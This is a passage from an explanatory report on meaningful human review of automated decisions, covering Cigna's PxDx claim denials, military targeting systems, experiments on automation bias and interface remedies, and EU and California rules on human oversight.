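Former employees of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, say its doctors worked this way. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses it accepts as a reason for each. When a claim's diagnosis is not on the list for that procedure, the software flags the claim and a company doctor signs the denial.

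According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 at a time. Former employees said the doctors did not open patient files.

Even without the 1.2-second figure, the number of denials suggests that reviews were short. One doctor signed 121,000 denials in January and February 2022, a period with about 40 working days. A doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

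One patient had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no earlier record of a deficiency, although he could hardly have had such a record without a test. He then appealed to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found that the test had been justified.

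This case shows that PxDx denials could be wrong, but not how often they were. Appeals are a poor guide to the error rate because few people make them. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial, according to a company document that ProPublica found. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against Cigna puts the share of policyholders who appeal denied claims at about 0.2%. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, 30,000 people would have had grounds to appeal, but only 1,500 of them would have done so at the higher rate and 60 at the lower rate.

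The doctors probably worked fast because the process was meant to save the cost of reading files, not because of an unexpected backlog. Former executives said that a conventional denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap procedures, it had cost Cigna less to pay every claim unread. In 2014, the company added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim.

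Under the checking rule described earlier, opening the file was not worth the cost to Cigna either before or after the change. The change altered the decision Cigna made without checking. The insurer loses money when it wrongly pays a claim, but someone else bears the loss when it wrongly refuses one. The 1.2 seconds may therefore reflect the company's incentives more than the doctors' response to time pressure.

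Cigna disputes much of this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it was incorrect to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. It also says the process only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. Whether the software counts as AI matters little for human oversight, since it flags a claim and a person has to approve the denial.

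A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that Cigna automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. The leaked figures are compatible with this. If 300,000 denials were just under 1% of two months' claims, Cigna would have received a little over 30 million claims, or fewer than two for each of its 18 million customers. But the number of claims Cigna paid does not show how carefully its doctors checked the ones they denied.

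The company also says it reviews claims after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of the review. It says most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. If so, doctors and clinics would bear much of the loss from wrong denials.

The courts have not settled what the doctors did. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed because Cigna itself required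 a doctor to evaluate medical need.

By August 2026, the case had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to let the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October 2026. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers have agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both cases.

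### Lavender and the Minab school strike

Accounts of review times in war are harder to check, because armed forces rarely publish their records. Israel's military has used a system called Lavender to identify suspected combatants in Gaza. In April 2024, the online magazine +972 quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The military replied that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

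Kahn and colleagues, in their paper on the West Point cadets, conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept under the rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote that cites a single 2024 source, and they treat the wider controversy as outside the scope of their paper. The footnote is a reason to doubt the early reports, but it doesn't refute them.

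Both accounts may be partly true, since commanders could accept a high risk of error and also give officers little time. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. If commanders approve strikes on people who are 80% likely to be combatants, one in five of them will not be combatants, even if an officer spends an hour confirming the estimate. More time would help only if the officer could find new evidence or apply a stricter standard.

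The United States used a comparable system, Palantir's Maven, in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven gave senior commanders in minutes information that had once taken hours or days to reach them. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting operation in Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Cutting staff this much saves time and money but leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

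Palantir's Maven software helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

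A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer than that on each strike. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had more than an hour per target, and they may have done some of the work before the war.

The proposed causes also imply different failures of oversight. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who checked the target against it would have approved the target however long the check took. If someone gave a warning that others ignored, evidence against the strike was available, and approving it could be a commission error. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the strike can't be used as evidence for either explanation.

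### Two missile systems and opposite mistakes

People under pressure can also disregard a system that is right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship.

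The ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified an aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending, and fired. They made this error even though the Navy has several sailors work on identifying a radar contact and trained them to treat the decision as their own responsibility.

It is unclear whether the crew distrusted the system or misread it. The 2024 report says they did not seem to recognise the information, while the later West Point paper says they rejected it. A clearer display may help a crew that overlooks correct information, but a crew that dismisses it may need better reasons to trust the system. More scepticism towards the system would not have saved the airliner in either case.

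The US Army's Patriot missile system works in much the same way as AEGIS, but the Army encouraged its operators to trust it. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default because operators would have very little time to decide, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of these incidents, a person had confirmed the attack on a misidentified target.

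Operators of both systems had to decide quickly, but the Vincennes crew acted against correct information, while Patriot operators confirmed wrong identifications. This fits the idea that people in a hurry rely on what they already expect, whether an enemy attack or a reliable machine. But these few accidents are known because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how often crews under similar pressure made the right decision.

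### Approving the actions of AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents review recommendations many times a day, usually with far less at stake. An agent may ask for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. An acceptance rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check, since most requests may be harmless.

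Experienced users check fewer individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that newer users let an AI agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be a better use of their attention, but it also exposes them to omission errors, because no approval request prompts them to look. The figures don't show which approach catches more mistakes. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who keep using it for hundreds of sessions probably trusted it more from the start.

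### What a short review time can prove

If reviewers spend an average of m seconds on each case and a proper check takes at least t seconds, the share of cases properly checked can't be higher than m ÷ t. The table applies this limit to three of the figures above.

| Average time per case | Share that could have had 30 seconds | Share that could have had 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds (Cigna, from leaked documents) | at most 4% | at most 0.4% |
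| 20 seconds (Lavender, disputed) | at most 67% | at most 7% |
| 15 minutes (child welfare teams) | up to 100% | up to 100% |

Cigna's doctors may have reviewed some claims even if they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. A doctor who signed 98% of denials in 0.2 seconds each and spent 50 seconds on each of the others would have the same average, and would have examined one claim in 50.

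The result also depends on whether reviewers have enough time for what they are supposed to find out. The pathologists described earlier could make a reasonable estimate from a tissue image in ten seconds. A Cigna doctor who only had to confirm that a diagnosis was missing from a list might need even less time, but would have to open the patient's file to find out whether that patient needed the test.

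Sometimes the recorded time covers only the last step of a review. A child welfare team might discuss a report for 15 minutes before the supervisor enters the decision in two seconds. Someone who saw only the software's log would think that nobody had considered the case. Similarly, an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be relying on days of work by analysts, or the target may have had no earlier review. To find out which, an investigator needs to know who examined what before the approval.

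People may also have done some of the thinking before any case arrived. Whoever drew up Cigna's list had to decide which diagnoses justify which tests, and may have done so carefully. But they were making a medical judgement about patients in general, and couldn't identify in advance which patients would be exceptions.

A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the recommendation. In the prescribing experiment, many students opened the drug reference, which contradicted a false alarm about a safe medicine, but still left the medicine out. The best evidence of checking in these workplaces comes from Allegheny County, although the researchers there had no data on review times. Call screeners investigated many of the reports whose scores were too low, and they could not have identified those reports from the scores alone.

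## Changing the work and the interface

If reviewers approve recommendations without reading them, an office can give them more time, change what the screen shows, or make it easier to ask a colleague. Such changes often fail to help. Among the experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which the intervention made people's reliance on a system more appropriate, five in which it made reliance less appropriate, and six with no clear effect. Whether a change helps depends largely on why reviewers aren't checking. Extra time does little for reviewers who lack the evidence to judge a recommendation, and if they have only three seconds to read the evidence, improving it won't help much either.

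### Protected time

The most direct remedy for time pressure is a minimum time for each case. Rastogi and colleagues tested one with 47 online participants, who saw an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a class and then made their own. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction.

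Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree in general. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the trend is compatible with a rise of about 2 to 27 percentage points.

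Going from 10 to 25 seconds also multiplies the staff time by two and a half, and some of that time goes unused. Only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all the time they had. An employer can lock the "approve" button for 25 seconds, but the reviewer may not spend that time examining the recommendation.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

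In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three alternatives to showing an AI's suggestion immediately, with 199 online participants. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

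| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because people did worse on meals where the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the table, accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, and there were three times as many of them as meals where the AI was wrong. The three steps did not differ clearly from one another, so designers can't use the experiment to choose between them.

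Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs with AI, when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. The groups with an AI critic, described earlier, showed a similar mismatch between ratings and results.

The benefit may also depend on the reviewer. Among participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking, agreement with the AI's wrong choices fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their evidence is modest, because falls of 20 and 13 points are not very different in samples of this size, and with forcing both groups found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong.

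Forcing steps can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Perhaps thinking harder helps less with forecasting than with judging a photo of a meal, where the answer is visible in the photo.

### Face matching

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on separating people's judgement from the advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

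In one experiment, 80 people saw the model's answer either alongside each pair of face photographs or only if they pressed a key. They pressed it for 27% of the pairs. Having to ask made them slightly less accurate when the model was right. They were somewhat more accurate when it was wrong, but this difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, 77 people always saw the answer and could sometimes choose whether to see a score for how similar the faces were. They seem to have asked for the score mostly when they already doubted the answer, and they then rejected the answer more often, even when it was right.

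In the remaining experiment, 86 people saw the model's answer on the screen while judging some pairs. For other pairs, they judged first and saw the answer only if it contradicted theirs. The table shows their final decisions, calculated from the shares that Kokje and colleagues report.

| | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong although the model was right | 6% | 4% |
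| Wrong in the same way as the model | 28% | 38% |
| Accuracy overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Participants were sceptical when the model contradicted them. They kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the model was wrong, but also kept a wrong answer 41% of the time when the model was right. This fits the researchers' conclusion that separating judgement from advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

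However, people's final decisions in this experiment contained more of the model's mistakes, because people had made many of the same mistakes on their own. In 26% of the pairs that the model got wrong, the person's first answer matched the model's, so nothing prompted the person to look again. An office that shows advice only after a disagreement needs another way to find these shared errors, such as having someone else review a sample of the cases where the person and the model agreed.

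All three experiments provide more evidence about how people respond to correct advice than about how they respond to mistakes, because the model erred on only about three pairs in every 40. With so many correct answers, even a small rise in under-reliance can cancel out the gain from catching more mistakes.

Advice that arrives late may also go unused. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested time-critical medical decisions in which a recommendation appeared after a delay. When the recommendation was wrong, people switched to a wrong answer only twice after it appeared. But when it was right, people who had already chosen a wrong answer kept it 51 times and corrected it only 15 times. The delay protected people from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice.

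A reviewer's first judgement should also stay hidden from the system until the system has produced its own answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), an AI asked doctors whether they wanted to share their assessment before it analysed the case. As the title indicates, what doctors tell the AI can steer its recommendations toward accurate or harmful ones. If a doctor enters a wrong diagnosis and the AI builds on it, their agreement is no longer evidence that the diagnosis is right.

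Buçinca and colleagues suggest keeping the strictest steps for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Someone would have to identify those cases in advance.

### Sending hard cases to slower review

Suppose a reviewer has 420 minutes a day for 140 cases, or three minutes each. Of these cases, 28 are complex and need 12 minutes each, while the other 112 are simple and need one. Giving every case three minutes would provide a quarter of the time a complex case needs and three times what a simple one needs.

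Giving each case the time it needs would take 448 minutes (12 minutes for each of the 28 complex cases and 1 minute for each of the other 112), which is 28 more than the reviewer has. The office could reduce the caseload to 131 cases with the same mix, or allow only 25 complex cases a day. If it does neither, the reviewer will have to decide which cases to rush, and the schedule will not show which ones they were.

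Sorting cases this way helps only if the slow queue contains enough of the system's mistakes. Suppose 14 of the 140 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches 20% of errors when spending one minute per case, 50% with three minutes and 80% with 12. A reviewer who spent three minutes on every case would catch seven errors.

| Wrong recommendations in the slow queue (of 14) | Errors caught |
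|---|---|
| 12 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 4.6 |

To do better than it would by giving every case equal time, the office must put more than half of the errors in a queue that holds a fifth of the cases. If it sorts cases no better than chance, the queue will contain about three errors, and the reviewer will catch fewer than before despite working longer.

### Who decides that a case is complex

Many systems attach a confidence level to each recommendation, so an office can send the low-confidence cases to slower review. Rastogi and colleagues proved that when total time is fixed, it is best to give low-confidence cases as much time as possible and the others the minimum. They assumed that extra time improves decisions on low-confidence cases and never improves them on high-confidence ones.

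They then tested the policy with 479 people on the same student task. The AI had high confidence in 20 of the 40 cases and low confidence in the rest. One group had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 seconds for the others, and another group had about 18 seconds for every case. These two groups had almost the same overall accuracy (61.0% and 61.5%).

Extra time helped only when participants also knew why they had it. Another group had the same 25 and 10 seconds but could see whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was wrong with low confidence, this group got 43.8% of cases right, compared with 37.5% for those with extra time but no label and 36.4% for those with equal time. No group had the label without the extra time, so the label may explain most of the improvement.

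The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. The AI was right in 70% of the high-confidence cases and 60% of all cases, so six of its 16 errors were in the group that reviewers had only 10 seconds to judge. People working alone got only 30% of those cases right, even with 25 seconds. If a system is confident but wrong, a shorter time limit may therefore rush reviewers through the cases they find hardest.

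Reviewers could decide for themselves which cases need more time, but a reviewer who mistakes a complex case for a simple one will not ask for it, and one with a quota has a reason not to ask. Fixed rules, such as slow review for every patient who takes more than eight medicines, are harder to evade, but they miss short files that look simple because an important fact is missing.

The office can test any sorting method by moving a random sample of "simple" cases into the slow queue. Moving three a day would add 33 minutes of daily work in the staffing example and give the office a sample of 60 cases in 20 working days. If careful review finds six wrong recommendations among them, the sorting isn't working, because the quick queue contains about ten errors a day.

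### When the system gives no advice

A system can also withhold its recommendation in some cases and leave those cases to the reviewer. In Rastogi's experiment, people who worked without the AI correctly decided 62% of the cases in which it was wrong and had low confidence, far more than anyone who saw its advice. But an office can't withhold only the wrong recommendations, so reviewers would also lose correct advice given with low confidence.

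In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it at random. The researchers kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI didn't always offer a recommendation, apparently because they found it less tiring to weigh fewer recommendations against their own views. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the same people would also accept more wrong recommendations from a system that makes mistakes.

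### Breaking a recommendation into parts

A reviewer who can't check a whole recommendation may be able to check pieces of it. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which an AI split a data-analysis task into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made the results easier to verify and correct. In an insurance claim, the pieces might be the date of the accident, the damaged parts and the price of each part, each linked to the photograph or invoice line that supports it.

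Reviewers must be able to compare the pieces with something other than the system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that combined each car's photograph and specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photograph and the specifications.

The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Seeing whether they agreed therefore did not make errors in the advice easier to find. Participants who saw the conclusions agree still followed the advice more often, while seeing them disagree did not change participants' decisions.

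The test was deliberately hard. In many real systems, errors probably are more likely when the parts disagree, and reviewers who learn this from experience might use it. But the experiment is a reason not to assume they will. The researchers suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict means for the advice's reliability.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, also compared an overall score with its parts. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants using a dashboard. Half saw one overall score for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw the separate ratings stayed on the opening page longer (about 181 seconds instead of 106 in the first of two tasks), but they didn't look at more of the applicants' details,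 where the evidence was, or choose better applicants.

Source evidence has to be quick to reach and specific enough to show when a recommendation is wrong. A doctor with one minute to check a recommendation can use a link to the relevant blood test, but may not find that test in time if the link opens a 40-page medical file.

### Making a colleague available

In the staffing example, suppose the reviewer wants a second opinion on seven of the 28 complex cases, and each opinion takes a colleague ten minutes.

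| Arrangement | Staff minutes for 140 cases |
|---|---|
| Three minutes for every case | 420 |
| 12 minutes for 28 cases and one minute for 112 | 448 |
| The same, and a colleague reads seven cases alone | 518 |
| The same, and the reviewer joins the colleague for the ten minutes | 588 |

Reading the file alone takes less time and keeps the colleague's opinion independent, so the office could reserve discussion for disagreements. If the two disagree about two of the seven cases and discuss each for five minutes, the total is 538 minutes.

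Somebody's quota has to be lowered to allow for these minutes. A reviewer with a target of 140 cases at three minutes each falls more than three cases behind with every ten-minute conversation, and 23 cases behind after seven such conversations. Telling staff they are free to ask for help does little under such a target. In the film-review experiment described earlier, most people never asked for a second opinion even though it took only a click.

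Software can also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a prototype for psychologists in which confirming the AI's recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires an extra step to attest to the decision, meant to discourage impulsive changes. Written reasons for overrides can also help an office find faults in its system. But a reviewer with a minute per case may agree because it is quicker. The office could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

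Statistics about what colleagues usually do are an easy substitute for asking them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), an AI showed clinicians how often their peers had taken an action. In four cases, clinicians rejected their own plans because they saw that very few peers had done the same. This could prevent a mistake, but it could also lead a doctor to reject the right treatment for an unusual patient.

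### Escalation

When a reviewer needs more than an opinion, they can refer the case to a specialist who has the time to investigate it and the authority to overrule the system. It is easy to underestimate how much specialist time this takes. If ten reviewers each refer seven cases a day, one specialist with 420 minutes has six minutes for each, half of what the original reviewer had for a complex case. Giving each case 12 minutes would take two full-time specialists.

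Reviewers who can escalate a case may also be tempted to leave the checking to the specialist, as the partners in the chemical-plant experiment seem to have left it to each other. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they pass on a case could help, since people in similar experiments checked more when they expected feedback on their own work. The office could also use these records to see which reviewers pass on cases they could have decided, and which never pass on any.

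### Warnings and reminders

Training staff is cheaper than hiring them. Kupfer and colleagues compared two kinds of message in their experiment on assessing job applicants. In each of two tasks, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' details.

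One group read how the AI processed applications, that similar systems had made errors, and that checking the dashboard's assessment was essential. Another group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they had to check the assessment and explain their reasoning afterwards. A control group read only how to use the dashboard.

In the first task, people who had read about errors opened an average of 15 pages of detailed ratings, compared with 8 in the control group and 10 in the group reminded of their responsibility. In the second task, they spent about twice as long as the control group on transcripts of the applicants' answers to a chatbot. The reminder of responsibility made no significant difference to checking, although people who read it reported feeling more responsible.

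Both messages told people to check, so the instruction alone can't explain the difference. In the terms of the checking rule, knowing that a system makes mistakes raises people's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, which gives them more reason to check. A reminder of responsibility could work by raising the stakes, but these students had little to lose, and a professional who could face a lawsuit might react differently.

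The warning had a statistically significant effect on only four of the 18 measures of checking, and the extra checking did not lead to better choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. However, people who had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly. An organisation that evaluates its training by asking staff how well they now decide could therefore conclude that the training works when the decisions are no better.

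### Planting errors to test the review

To find out whether any of these remedies works, an office has to know how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. Normally it doesn't know which recommendations are wrong, but it can plant some by attaching wrong recommendations to cases with a known answer and putting them in the normal queue. It then counts how many the reviewers approve. It must remove these cases before anyone acts on them.

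Override rates are no substitute, as the example of Reviewers A and B showed. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all cases, including 20.8% where its advice was correct. The AI was right 75% of the time, so they rejected about 28% of its correct recommendations and 39% of its wrong ones.

An office needs quite a few planted errors to estimate how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches six out of eight, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 93%. With 30 out of 40, the range narrows to about 60% to 86%. Planting two errors a day among 140 cases would give the office 40 in 20 working days and take about six minutes of each reviewer's day.

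Planting many more errors would change what the test is meant to measure. Rastogi and colleagues limited the number of reversed predictions because participants might have stopped trusting an AI that was obviously wrong so often. If a system normally errs in 2% of cases, two planted errors a day would raise the rate a reviewer sees to about 3.4%, and ten would raise it to more than 8%.

The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. In the face-matching experiments, each block included a man and a woman whom the AI labelled as the same person. An error like this is a good way to find participants who aren't paying attention, but catching it doesn't show that someone can tell two similar-looking men apart.

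Even carefully made test errors can be too easy to catch. Rastogi's participants rejected between 48% and 67% of the predictions that the researchers had reversed. Judging by the AI's reported accuracy, seven of its other 28 predictions were genuine mistakes. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of those 28 predictions, so they caught at most about 40% of the genuine mistakes. The researchers had reversed predictions that the AI had got right, while its genuine mistakes were probably in cases that were hard for people too. An office would get a more realistic test by reusing mistakes that its system has made and that someone later discovered.

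Planted errors measure over-reliance but not under-reliance, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch them all. The office therefore also needs cases where it knows the recommendation is right, preferably including some that look odd at first. With both kinds, it can compare reviewers before and after a change, such as a longer minimum review time or a new screen, and see whether they have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or only more suspicious.

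## What rules ask of human reviewers

Employers can limit caseloads, plant test errors and make colleagues available even if no law requires it. Two laws govern human review of automated decisions in the European Union: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, whose rules on human oversight start to apply in December 2027. Both require more than a person's presence, but neither sets a minimum time per case.

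### When a human reviewer counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

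If a reviewer plays a real part in the decision, Article 22 no longer applies. An organisation therefore has a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they last revised in 2018, which the Spanish authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and the review must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a system's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

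In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation relies on that score decisively. Article 22 can therefore apply to the score even if a bank clerk formally approves or rejects each loan.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament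 come next. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

### The AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines whether this division matches the causes of automation bias.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

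Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article mentions caseloads or case complexity. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time and a colleague to consult, but that is an interpretation.

The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

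Laux and Ruschemeier note that the provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and much of the social environment. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias. They argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also make reviewers aware of the bias as far as they control its causes. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

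Making reviewers aware of automation bias may also do little to reduce it. In the crew experiment described earlier, students who learned about the bias made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only tell reviewers that the bias exists, and argue that the Act should require measures that reduce it.

They also warn of the opposite mistake: a provider trying to comply could design a system that encourages reviewers to overrule it too often, which would harm the deployer and the people concerned. The Act does not mention bias against automated advice, although several of the experiments described earlier found that people rejected many correct recommendations.

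The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. They will apply to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA.

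The amendment leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakens a more general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge. Once Article 26 applies, reviewers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary" training.

Many of the systems described so far would fall outside these rules. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover Lavender. Its list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but probably not the system in the earlier examples that recommends paying car repair bills. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

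### California's rule for health insurers

A California law, SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, specifies what reviewers must consider when health insurers use AI, an algorithm or other software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The software itself may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

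A doctor who signs a denial without considering the patient's history therefore breaks the rule, even if the doctor is competent. An insurer can't avoid the rule by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI, because the law also covers other software.

California's law sets no minimum review time, but it names the evidence a doctor must consider, which makes short reviews easier to challenge. An investigator can compare the time a doctor spent with the time it takes to read a patient's history. The law doesn't require a second reviewer, and it doesn't cover many employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law governs.

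The rule applies to decisions against the patient, so an insurer can still let software approve claims. This focuses doctors' time on the decisions most likely to harm patients. Insurers also have a reason to approve cheap procedures automatically, because each denial now requires a doctor's time.

### What official guidance adds

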